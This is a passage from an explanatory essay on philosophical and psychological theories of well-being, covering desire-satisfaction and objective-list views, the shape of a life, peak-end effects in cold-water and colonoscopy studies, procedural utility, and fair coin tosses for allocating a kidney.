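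This repair changes who does the ranking but keeps the same domain. James Griffin pointed out that with the right training he might love caviar, but that giving it to him now would not benefit him. Some theorists therefore ask what his informed self would want for his actual, untrained self. But an informed self might despise the ignorant one and wish him ill, and if the theorist stipulates that the informed self wants what is good for the actual one, the theory becomes circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* argues that if caviar benefits someone who does not want it, the theory is an objective-list view that uses hypothetical desires to discover what belongs on the list.

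Heathwood thinks the pie example doesn't require any change to the desire-satisfaction theory. Eating the pie is good in itself for the person who wants it, but bad for him overall because the illness will frustrate many of his other desires. A similar answer can be given to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He prefers the monastery because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener. Life outside may still be better for him if it would fulfil more of the desires he would come to have there.

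This answer depends on desires people would have in lives they do not lead, and circumstances can shape those desires for the worse. Someone who cannot get what she wants may stop wanting it. A girl with no chance of schooling may come to want only what her village offers, and then she gets everything she wants. Heathwood grants that her situation seems unfortunate and that a desire theorist may be unable to say so. Better information may not change her desires, because she may already know what school is like and have trained herself not to care.

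Parfit's method for comparing alternatives partly solves this problem. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, and being glad of his choice whichever he makes. If only the preferences he ends up with count, the evening at home is better if he stays in and the party is better if he goes out, so each is better than the other. He avoids this contradiction by asking how glad he would be in each case. If he would be only mildly glad of the party but very glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. By the same reasoning, the girl would be better off with schooling if it would fulfil stronger desires than the few she has now. The method therefore compares whole lives, including the desires people have in them.

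Heathwood describes a difficult case for this method, in which a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career. None of these appeals to you, but he also offers a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing the old ones. More of your desires would be satisfied than in your present life, so the method implies that the new life is better for you. Heathwood accepts this conclusion, though he would turn the offer down. Judging both lives by your present desires would avoid the conclusion, but would bring back the contradiction about the party and the play. Another response is to discount some desires because of how they arose. This adds a requirement about procedure that comes from the theorist rather than the person, since someone who has taken the pill no longer minds how she came to want her new life.

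Parfit offers a different repair, which is to count only *global* desires, meaning desires about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug, so that you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will never run out. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires minus frustrated ones, the addiction makes you better off. For example, if fulfilling each morning's desire adds 5 and frustrating your standing wish not to be an addict subtracts 2 a day, your daily total rises by 3. If only global desires count, the addiction makes you worse off, because you would prefer a life without it.

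Global desires rank trajectories, and what someone wants at a particular moment matters only through its place in the life she prefers. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that this view agrees in every case with the theory that well-being is satisfaction with one's life, and that no other theory leaves it up to you what makes your life go well. Heathwood is unconvinced by Parfit's drug example. He argues that if you want the injection while you are having it, then on Parfit's own account of pleasure you enjoy it, which makes the addiction more like a harmless taste for morning coffee. He also asks what the global view implies for people who live in the moment and have no desires about their lives as a whole.

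### Self-sacrifice

Overvold raised a different problem, that desire-satisfaction views seem to make self-sacrifice impossible. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and against the person's own interests. But if it is voluntary, it is what she most wants to do, and if it is also informed, a desire-satisfaction view seems to imply that it is best for her.

One repair is to ignore desires for other people's good or for moral ideals. This removes other people's lives from the domain, which goes too far, because devoted parents do seem to gain when their children flourish. Heathwood replies that a theory that adds up desires can allow for self-sacrifice without restricting which desires count. Suppose a woman turns down a place at a music school to nurse her father. At that moment his comfort is what she wants most, with a strength of 10. But over the following years the decision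 frustrates desires about music that add up to 25, so she is worse off overall.

Nursing: 10 − 25 = −15

Music school: −10 + 25 = 15

A person can do what she most wants to do, knowing what she will lose, and be worse off for it. A theory on which the best life is simply the one a person most prefers cannot account for this.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well-being?*, proposes another revision to the desire-satisfaction view. He distinguishes wanting something in the sense of being disposed to try to get it from wanting it in the sense of being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only the second kind of desire matters to well-being. A daughter who nurses her father gladly therefore gains something that one who does so only out of duty does not. Desires about any fact can still count on this view, but a person's feelings about the fact play a larger role.

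### Goods on a list

A fully informed person may still have strange desires. John Rawls imagined a highly intelligent man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics and goes on counting. A desire theorist has to accept that this may be the best life for him, but an objective-list theorist can say that he is missing something good.

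The two views also explain ordinary cases in opposite directions. Both can agree that the deception in C is bad for the student, but a desire theorist thinks it is bad for her because she wants not to be deceived, while an objective-list theorist thinks people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them.

John Finnis's list has seven goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Griffin's includes accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and autonomy. Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be, so someone who fasts by choice has a good that a starving person lacks. Guy Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Christopher Rice's *Defending the Objective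 List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) suggests loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure.

These items belong to different domains. Enjoyment is an experience, while health is a world state, since a doctor can assess it today without knowing how the patient came to be well. Achievement is a feature of a trajectory. A climber has to aim at the summit and get herself there, and a helicopter would put her in the same place without the achievement. Thomas Hurka, who thinks things are good for people because they perfect human nature, holds that harder goals make for greater achievements. Autonomy is largely a matter of procedure, because it concerns who decides.

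Other items belong to more than one domain. Friendship requires warm feelings, a shared past, and a friend who really has the feelings she shows. Knowledge looks like a state, but it also depends on how the belief came about, since a lucky guess is not knowledge. Nussbaum's capabilities depend on what a person could have done, which a list of what she did would not show. An objective-list theorist can therefore agree with a desire theorist that facts of every kind affect well-being. They disagree about whether those facts matter because the person wants them.

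Critics ask why a list should contain these items rather than others. Fletcher replies that every theory has to start from something it cannot explain. A hedonist cannot explain why pleasure is good for people, and a desire theorist cannot explain why getting what they want is. To decide what to include, he proposes a test much like holding the rest fixed. Two people start with exactly the same goods, and then one of them gets something extra. If she now seems better off, the extra item may belong on the list. If more of an item already on the list makes no difference, it may have to come off. The results are only provisional, because an item may seem good only when another good accompanies it. For example, knowledge may seem good only when it is also an achievement or an exercise of intellectual virtue.

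The test relies on the judgement of whoever runs it, and others may judge differently. A longer list also needs rules for trading its items off against one another. Heathwood says a complete theory would supply these rules, and Fletcher leaves the question open.

Peter Railton objects that nothing can be good for a person if she is entirely indifferent to it. A list made up of social roles and kinds of work would imply that someone could hate every part of her life and still be doing well. Fletcher answers that every item on his own list requires some favourable attitude. Friendship requires affection, and nobody can achieve something without having aimed at it. This rules out the worst cases, but not all of them. Fletcher notes that an ascetic who dreads pleasure may still feel it, and that a hedonist must then call it good for him. Similarly, a hermit might feel the affection that friendship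 requires and still wish that he had no friends.

Parfit ends by suggesting that the two views may be combined: what is good for people may be to have things like knowledge and love while strongly wanting them. Someone with only the thing or only the desire would gain little or nothing. This would partly satisfy both sides, though theorists would still have to argue about which things to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the objection that lists are elitist by arguing that a view about what is good for someone does not by itself permit anyone to impose it on her, and that a list can include autonomy.

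### The essay under three theories

How an objective-list theorist judges C and D depends on whether the list includes bad things as well as good ones. Parfit's sample list of bad things includes deception and manipulation, which both count against C. Rice argues in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* that false beliefs and failed projects are not bad in themselves, though they can block goods such as knowledge and achievement. On that view, the student's false belief in C and her failure in D deprive her of something good without adding anything bad. The table below uses the three desires from the start of this section and assumes that the coached essay is a real achievement.

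| | Hedonism | Desire-satisfaction view | Objective-list view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Experiences | Any facts that she wants for their own sake | Goods from several domains, such as health, achievement, autonomy and enjoyment |
| Whose verdict counts | How her life feels to her decides, even if she cares more about other things | Hers, either as it is or as it would be with full information | Nobody's, since wanting a thing does not make it good |
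| A: coached | Best, level with C | Best (12) | Best: an achievement, her own decisions and well-founded pride |
| B: openly ghostwritten | Below A and C, because she feels less pride | 4 | No achievement, but she knows the truth and has agreed |
| C: secretly ghostwritten | Best, level with A | Worst (−2), but level with A if only her beliefs count | Pride without achievement, knowledge or consent |
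| D: alone | Probably worst, because of her disappointment | 2, but above B if authorship matters more to her than passing | Her own decisions and effort, but little achievement |

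## Trajectories: the order and shape of events

Some goods, such as achievement, depend on what came before. A stronger claim is that how good a life is for the person living it depends on its whole course, not only on its final state and the sum of its moments. A hedonist who judges a life by adding up its moments has to deny this.

### Two lives with the same total

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman (1991) compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, followed by setbacks, then success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. Velleman thinks most people would call the first life better, even if every good or bad stretch in one life had an equally good or bad stretch in the other, so that the totals were the same.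 Dorsey (2015) calls the general claim, that the order of good and bad times can affect how good a life is, the "shape of a life hypothesis".

Velleman thinks that even people who don't prefer the rising life can see that preferring it is reasonable, which is all his argument needs. If a good life were only a large sum of good moments, the preference would be a mistake, like thinking that 1 + 4 is more than 4 + 1. He also points out that nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and concludes that the subject is already "fifteen years to the good", with that much well-being secured whatever happens next.

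Michael Slote had explained such cases by giving more weight to goods that come later in life. Suppose four stages of the rising life are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those of the falling life 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both add up to 10. If the last two stages count double, the rising life is ahead:

Rising: 1 + 2 + (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) = 17

Falling: 4 + 3 + (2 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 13

Velleman has two objections to weighting the stages of a life by when they occur. He suspects that a politician who could have ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, would not care which. The politician would care if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow climb and the earlier one before a collapse. Weights also imply that a happy enough childhood can make up for anything. If the first stage of the falling life were worth 8 instead of 4, the two lives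 would be equally good. Velleman thinks that no amount of earlier happiness can make up for certain turns in a life's story.

Velleman's own explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A politician who has toiled for years may win office, or he may win the lottery and retire. Both may improve his situation by the same amount, but the election makes his toil a good investment, while the lottery makes it superfluous. But Velleman rejects the idea, which Dorsey accepts for fulfilled desires, that later events can make someone better off at an earlier time. No one says that a man's youth was less hard than it seemed because his hopes came true at fifty. Velleman concludes that people have an interest in doing well at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life, and that the value of a life cannot be calculated from how well each moment goes.

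Velleman illustrates this with two lives. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows at once. In the other, the couple's ten unhappy years lead to lasting happiness together. Suppose the bad years are worth −2 each and the good years +3 each in both lives. The numbers are then the same and come in the same order, so any formula that uses only amounts and their order gives both lives the same value. If the second life is better, as Velleman thinks, that is because of how its events are connected, which a curve of well-being over time does not show.

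A desire theorist could say that the divorced person has an unfulfilled desire to make the first marriage work. Velleman answers by supposing that the person also has an equally strong desire to start again with someone new, but never acts on it during those ten years. Each ending now fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other, yet Velleman still prefers the ending in which the person's efforts pay off. A desire theorist who counts Parfit's global desires can accept this verdict, because most people also want a life in which their efforts are not wasted. The two would then disagree about someone who has no such desire.

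### What readers may add to the story

Defenders of adding up moments reply that readers do not imagine equal totals. They may picture a triumph at fifty as greater than any triumph at ten, and misery in old age as worse than misery in youth. Velleman doubts this, because he thinks people who prefer the rising life would be more likely to say that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse. But people's explanations of their own preferences are weak evidence of what caused those preferences.

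Anticipation and memory also complicate the comparison. Someone whose life is improving can look forward to the future and enjoy the contrast with her past, while someone whose life is declining may dread the future and miss the past. These feelings count toward each life's total of good and bad moments, so to keep the totals equal, a reader has to make the improving life worse in other ways, which few readers are likely to do.

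Levine's *happiness over the course of life* offers another explanation, that people hope their own happiest times are still to come and this hope influences how they view other lives. On this account, once a life is over there is nothing left to hope for, so the order of its good and bad years no longer matters.

The marriages are harder to explain away, since the bad years come first in both. But Velleman supposes that one person regards the first ten years as a dead loss and the other regards them as the foundation of her happiness, so a hedonist can doubt that two people with such different memories feel equally good from day to day.

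### Choosing between sequences

Economists usually assume that people want good things sooner rather than later. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners, and 86 percent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Only 20 percent of the students who preferred the French dinner wanted it in two months rather than in one. But when they were offered both dinners, a month apart, 57 percent put the Greek one first. The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home most nights anyway, so mentioning it only reminded the students that they were choosing a sequence.

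The effect is stronger when events are close together. The researchers asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with old friends and another with an irritating aunt who cooks badly. When the weekends were consecutive, 90 percent put the aunt first, but only 52 percent did when they were six months apart.

People also like to spread good things out. When another 51 museum visitors planned five Saturday nights, 88 percent preferred a French dinner on the third Saturday to one on the first, with the other nights at home. The researchers then added a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday to both plans, and 51 percent preferred the French dinner on the first. If the value of a plan were the sum of separate values for each Saturday, adding the same dinner to both plans would not change anyone's choice, but at least 39 percent of the visitors switched. Such preferences violate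 independence across time rather than across chance outcomes, which makes them hard to capture with rewards for single steps.

Loewenstein and Prelec propose a formula that accounts for the total, how much things improve over time and how evenly they are spread. At the end of each period, they compare what a person has received so far with what she would have received by then if the same total had come in equal instalments. The shortfall, d, is positive when she has received less than that, so better things are still to come.

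Value = total utility + β × (sum of the d's) + σ × (sum of the d's, ignoring minus signs)

A person with a positive β likes outcomes to improve over time, and one with a negative σ dislikes having them spread unevenly. For example, suppose a person with a β of 0.3 and a σ of −0.6 is planning dinners for three weekends, and a dinner at home is worth 0, a French dinner 1 and a lobster dinner 2.

French, home, home: 1 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.1

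Home, French, home: 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6

French, home, lobster: 3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 2.7

Home, French, lobster: 3 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 2.4

This person wants to wait for the French dinner if there is no lobster, but wants it at once if there is. The formula still uses only amounts and their order, so it would give Velleman's two marriages the same value.

Later experiments suggest that the preference for improvement depends on how researchers ask about it. In *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, Frederick and Loewenstein (2008) described an experiment with one task on each of three days: an electric shock followed by a blood sample, 90 seconds with a hand in ice water, and counting the word "the" in some paragraphs. Of 131 Princeton students who chose between this order and its reverse, 73 percent wanted to start with the shock. Other students named the smallest payment they would accept,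 and they did not ask for more when the shock came last. In another study, people chose whether to eat three ounces of ketchup that day, the next day or in three months, and 81 percent chose that day. Among people who named a price for each date, only 14 percent asked for less to eat it that day.

The preference also disappears when people construct the sequence themselves. A hundred people waiting for possible jury duty in Pittsburgh distributed 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Averaged across the three, 47 percent spread them roughly evenly, 27 percent made things get worse over time and 26 percent made them get better.

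Asking for prices makes people think about interest and delay, and asking for allocations lets them divide things equally without much thought, so neither is a neutral test. But choices between sequences may be just as superficial. Frederick and Loewenstein think that people often notice little more than that one sequence goes up and the other goes down. They may also expect 2, 3, 4 to continue to 5, even when the researcher tells them it stops, in which case they are choosing what they believe is a larger total.

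Willingness to give something up for a particular shape is better evidence of a real preference for it. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a 1999 study by Christopher Hsee in which people compared four dinners of rising value, worth $135 in total, with four of falling value, worth $145. Although 68 percent predicted that the rising series would be a better experience, 51 percent chose the falling one. About half would have given up $10 worth of food for the rising series.

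### Adding a better ending

People in these studies could read a whole sequence before choosing, but in everyday life people often choose whether to repeat something they remember. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, started the same way, but the water then warmed to about 15°C over another 30 seconds, which still hurt but usually hurt less. The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and over the last 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65 points.

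The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. Although the long trial included all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more, 22 of the 32 chose it. Of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose it, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a replication where participants did not rate their discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

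Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the *peak-end rule*, which says that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. The episode's length would then hardly matter, which psychologists call *duration neglect*. Varey and Kahneman had earlier found the same pattern when people judged strangers' discomfort from lists of ratings, one for every five minutes. People judged an episode rated 2, 5, 8 and 4 to be much less unpleasant than one rated 2, 5 and 8. The table compares three ways of combining the ratings, with higher numbers meaning more discomfort.

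| Discomfort every five minutes | Sum | Average | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 8, 6 | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |

Someone who adds the ratings will prefer the shortest episode, while someone who follows the peak-end rule will prefer either of the longer ones to it. Someone who averages all the ratings will welcome an extra five minutes rated 4 but not an extra five minutes rated 6.

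Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the peak-end pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients rated their pain every minute during procedures lasting 4 to 69 minutes. Their later judgements of the total pain closely followed how intense it had been at its worst and in the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as especially bad.

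Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried lengthening the procedure. For a random half of 682 outpatients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end. When patients ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences, with 8 as the worst, the average rank was 4.1 after the longer procedure and 4.6 after the ordinary one. About half of all patients returned for another colonoscopy over the following years, and the odds of returning were 1.41 times as high after the longer procedure.

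The most recent meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), combined 174 results. It supports duration neglect but is less clear about the peak-end rule. The peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations of it, and the effect of duration was close to zero. But the average of the whole experience predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Whether the experience was getting better or worse predicted them less well than either. People therefore seem to remember roughly how intense an experience was, more than its overall direction.

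### Mistake or preference?

The students who chose the long trial may have wanted a gentler ending, even if it meant extra pain, or they may have wanted less pain and misjudged which trial would give it to them. These explanations predict different choices if the students see both trials drawn as curves on the same scale, with the durations marked. If they made a mistake, they should switch to the short trial, because the drawing shows that the long one contains all the pain of the short one and more. If they have a preference about shape, most should choose the long trial again, because it still has the ending they want.

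Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, and the students' other answers support them. On average, the students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst. The first judgement conflicts with the ratings most of them had made at the time, and the second is false. Choosing a trial correlated strongly (0.80) with remembering less discomfort in it. Forgetting how long the trials lasted was not the main problem, since 17 of the 32 students said that the long trial had lasted longer, and beliefs about duration had little to do with the choices. One student compared the durations after choosing and muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

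The researchers also doubt that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in the cold water would choose another 30 seconds in slightly warmer water over a dry towel. This is plausible, but they did not offer anyone that choice. After choosing between the two trials, each student drew a chart of how the discomfort changed during each one, but the researchers did not then ask them to choose again.

The closest test of the drawn curves is *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009), which repeated Varey and Kahneman's task with 113 students. Some saw the strangers' discomfort ratings as lists of numbers and others saw them as bar charts. Students with lists largely ignored duration, while those with charts rated longer episodes as worse. Most students with lists averaged the ratings, and only 5 percent mainly added them, compared with 37 percent of those with charts. This is what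 we would expect if neglecting duration is a mistake, since the charts gave no new information and only made the total easier to see.

A second experiment makes the result less decisive. The original charts always had room for 50 minutes, so a short episode left much of the chart blank. When Liersch and McKenzie cut off the time axis at the end of each episode, participants partly neglected duration again, and the share who mainly added fell from 33 percent to 13 percent. Participants seem to have judged how much of the chart the bars filled. If so, their ratings may not reflect a considered view about pain, whether they come closer to a sum or to an average. Participants were also rating strangers' imaginary episodes rather than choosing what to go through themselves.

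On this evidence, a mistake better explains most of the cold-water choices. The students held false beliefs about the trials, and those beliefs fitted their choices. But the people who scheduled dinners could see the whole plan and had nothing to misremember, so the cold-water evidence doesn't show that every preference about order is a mistake.

Calling the preference a mistake doesn't settle what a doctor should do either. Kahneman and colleagues suppose that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain just to have a better memory of the procedure, yet most of those who had been through both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. People usually trust a choice more if it comes from experience, but here the experience has misled the person choosing. In the colonoscopy trial, a better memory also made patients somewhat more likely to come back, so a patient could reasonably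 accept a few more minutes of discomfort for that reason, without caring about the shape of the episode.

### Judging whole lives

Duration neglect also appears when people judge whole lives. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) had participants rate lives from brief descriptions. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. Participants also rated a terrible life as better with some only moderately bad years added.

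Both of the results that Diener and colleagues found fit Velleman's view that a person can reasonably be ready to die while she still has a few good months ahead, if living longer would make a worse ending to her story. But a rater who ignored the story and averaged the quality of the years would give the same answers. Suppose the wonderful life has 30 years at +4 and the extra five years are at +1. The total rises from 120 to 125, while the average falls from 4 to about 3.6. If the terrible life has 30 years at −4 and five more at −2, the total falls from −120 to −130, but the average improves from −4 to about −3.7.

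A test of Velleman's claim would keep the added years equally pleasant and vary their connection with what came before. For example, a woman might spend them with the daughter she had long tried to win back, or with new friends whose company she enjoys just as much. According to *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (2009), most research on endings has varied how pleasant they are rather than what they mean. That study examined events after a person's death, which cannot add to her experiences, and found that they changed how people rated her life. No way of combining her experiences can explain this, so the raters must have been responding to something else, perhaps to what the later events meant for her life. But the events also changed ratings of how happy she had been, which nothing after her death could alter, so some raters may simply have let good or bad news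 affect their judgement of everything about her.

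## Procedures: who decides and how

People may also care about who makes a decision and how. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it. If she has to choose a chair herself, she picks a less comfortable one, because she doesn't want to take the best seat for herself.

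Sen calls the final arrangement, in this case who sits where, the *culmination outcome*. The *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the arrangement came about and who chose it. The guest's preferences make sense as a ranking of comprehensive outcomes:

1. The host gives her the best chair.
2. She takes a plain chair.
3. She takes the best chair.

A ranking of culmination outcomes can't distinguish being given the chair from taking it, so it has to get either her wishes or her choice wrong. Concern for the other guests' comfort doesn't explain her behaviour, since they also lose the chair if the host gives it to her. She may be worried about what they will think of her, which would be another consequence of taking the chair. We could test this by letting her arrive early, when nobody would ever know how she got her seat.

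*Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) quotes a 1995 address in which Sen made a similar point about whole societies. He found it hard to believe that anyone could judge a distribution of well-being without asking whether charity, taxation or torture had produced it. Torture also causes pain, so it changes more than the procedure. But each person could end up with the same income under charity as under taxation, and many people would still care which was used.

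### Having a say

Research on procedural justice began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, who studied how people want their disputes settled. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which includes choosing the evidence and arguments the judge hears. People were often willing to leave the decision to a judge if they could present their own case. Thibaut and Walker thought this was mainly because people expect presenting their own case to produce a fairer verdict.

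In 1988 the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered another explanation: being heard shows people that they are respected members of the group. The two explanations lead to different predictions when speaking cannot change the outcome. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with students who had to meet a work goal. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some gave it only afterwards, and others gave none. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. The hope of influencing the goal can explain the first difference but not easily the second. However, the students were judging fairness, and people can consider a procedure fairer without wanting it more.

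Choices with money at stake are harder to interpret. Frey and colleagues describe a 1993 study of parties to lawsuits in American federal courts, with up to $800,000 in dispute. An arbitrator proposed an award, and each party could accept it or go to trial. How fair they thought the arbitration was predicted their decision better than how favourable the award was. But a party that thinks the arbitrator ignored its evidence has reason to expect a better result at trial, so it may reject the award for financial reasons.

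Voice is only one feature of a fair procedure. *Purely procedural preferences* (Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen, 2019) lists others from organisational psychology, including consistency, freedom from bias, accurate information and a way to correct mistakes. Most of these also tend to produce better decisions. The psychologists Russell Cropanzano and Maureen Ambrose concluded in 2001 that judgements about fair procedures derive, in some sense, from expectations about outcomes. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter has to give people two procedures with the same expected results and see whether they will pay for one of them, as Chlaß and colleagues did.

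### Procedural utility

Frey and colleagues define procedural utility as the well-being people gain from living and acting under particular procedures, apart from the results. They trace it to three psychological needs: autonomy (directing one's own actions), relatedness (belonging and being respected) and competence (feeling capable and effective). Institutions can serve or frustrate these needs directly, as when a constitution denies someone the vote. Institutions also affect how people treat one another, for example when labour law restrains a manager.

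Some of the evidence comes from Switzerland, where cantons differ in how easily citizens can call referendums. In a survey of more than 6,000 residents, people were more satisfied with their lives in cantons where referendums were easier to call. The difference was about three times as large for citizens as for foreigners, who live under the same policies but cannot vote. Frey and colleagues attribute citizens' extra satisfaction to taking part. But politicians may also favour people who can vote, in which case citizens get better results as well.

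Self-employed people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland are more satisfied with their work than employees with similar pay and hours. Frey and colleagues think this is because nobody gives them orders, though they admit the jobs may differ in other ways.

The value of a procedure may also depend on the result. People seem to mind an unfair trial more when they lose. But someone who loses under a fair procedure can't blame the procedure, which may make losing harder to bear. Among British workers these effects seem to cancel out, since having a say over pay raised satisfaction with pay equally among the well paid and the badly paid. If they don't cancel out elsewhere, a model has to rank combinations of procedure and result rather than add a fixed bonus for a fair procedure.

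Frey and colleagues understand utility here as either pleasure and pain or life satisfaction, so a hedonist can accept everything they report. The student whose essay was secretly ghostwritten feels as much autonomy as if she had written it herself. A stronger case for procedures would not depend on how anyone feels.

### One kidney, two patients

The economist Peter Diamond published such a case in 1967. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses a version in which a doctor has one kidney for two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin rather than simply pick someone.

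Suppose the doctor considers it equally good for either patient to get the kidney, and give each of these outcomes a utility of 1. If patient 1 gets the kidney with probability p and patient 2 gets it otherwise, then

EU = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1

If the two outcomes have equal utility, the expected utility is the same whatever the probability p that patient 1 gets the kidney. Picking patient 1 (p = 1) and tossing a coin (p = ½) therefore have the same expected utility. If giving the kidney to patient 1 had a utility of 1 and giving it to patient 2 had a utility of 0.8, tossing a coin would have an expected utility of 0.9, which is less than that of picking patient 1. Peitler (2024) explains in *Rational Bargaining* that the coin toss's expected utility is an average of the two utilities, so it can't be higher than both.

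The doctor who prefers the coin toss violates independence, as many people do in Allais's lotteries. She considers it equally good for either patient to get the kidney, so independence requires her to remain indifferent when each outcome is mixed with a 50 percent chance that patient 1 gets it. The first mixture gives patient 1 the kidney for certain, and the second is the coin toss.

Diamond was objecting to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. In 1955 Harsanyi had shown that if individuals and society both meet the conditions for expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the social ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. A dislike of unequal results doesn't avoid Diamond's objection, because one patient ends up with a kidney and the other without one whether or not the doctor tosses a coin. Only the chances beforehand are different:

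| | Patient 1's chance | Patient 2's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ |
| Pick patient 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bradley and Stefánsson propose that chances are good for people in themselves, and that a half-chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as a kidney. If each half-chance is worth 0.6, tossing a coin between two patients produces a total value of 1.2, while picking one of them produces 1. Another possible explanation is that the doctor cares about equal chances, as others care about equal incomes. The two explanations can favor different procedures. If chances matter more to some people than to others, a biased draw may produce the largest total, an implication that Bradley and Stefánsson accept. Someone who insists on a fair coin even then must value equality in the chances.

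Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should, if anything, follow higher standards of rationality than in their own affairs. Sen answered that a higher standard need not include independence, as *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts.

Peitler also sides with expected utility, and suspects that the coin appeals to people for reasons the case is supposed to exclude. A public toss may comfort the loser and ease the winner's conscience. It also prevents a biased doctor from favouring a friend, and is the obvious way to break a tie. People could favour the coin for any of these reasons without valuing the draw for its own sake. Peitler therefore asks us to imagine an unbiased decision-maker who tosses the coin in secret.

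The secret coin is a good test, though its appeal is weaker. Suppose the alternative is to give the kidney to whichever patient comes first in the alphabet, and neither patient will ever learn how the doctor decided. Anyone who would still accept a minute's delay to toss the coin cares about more than feelings, avoiding bias or breaking ties. Bradley and Stefánsson would support this preference, since they hold that a chance is good for a person whether or not that person wants it, but Peitler would call the preference irrational.

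Surveys show that people don't like random draws in general. When Frey and a colleague asked people how to allocate a good in short supply, only 14 percent considered a random draw fair. More people accepted a price rise, and about three quarters didn't object to first come, first served. But customers may differ in how much they need the good and how long they have queued, so these answers don't show what people consider fair when claims are equal.

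### The mother with one treat

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a family version of Diamond's problem. A mother has one indivisible treat. She doesn't mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to confirm in writing that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then shows his mother the statement and demands another toss, and she answers that he has had his chance.

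Benjamin's argument depends on the principle that a choice should be based only on what can still happen. His mother could now give Abigail the treat or toss a coin, as before. If she looked only ahead, she would have the same reason to toss again after every toss, and would never hand over the treat.

Her answer is that Benjamin has already had a fair chance, and that this changes what she owes him now. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that someone who values chances can reasonably reject Benjamin's principle and therefore carry out the mother's plan. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more generally that behaviour like the mother's need not be irrational if people value uncertain prospects in their own right, and not only for the outcomes they may lead to.

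### Writing the draw into the outcome

Someone who wants to keep expected utility can say that the doctor and the mother have more than two outcomes to rank. "Patient 1 gets the kidney after a fair draw" is different from "patient 1 gets the kidney because the doctor picked him". If the first has a utility of 1.2 and the second 1, and the same goes for patient 2, then

Coin: ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.2

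Pick patient 1: 1

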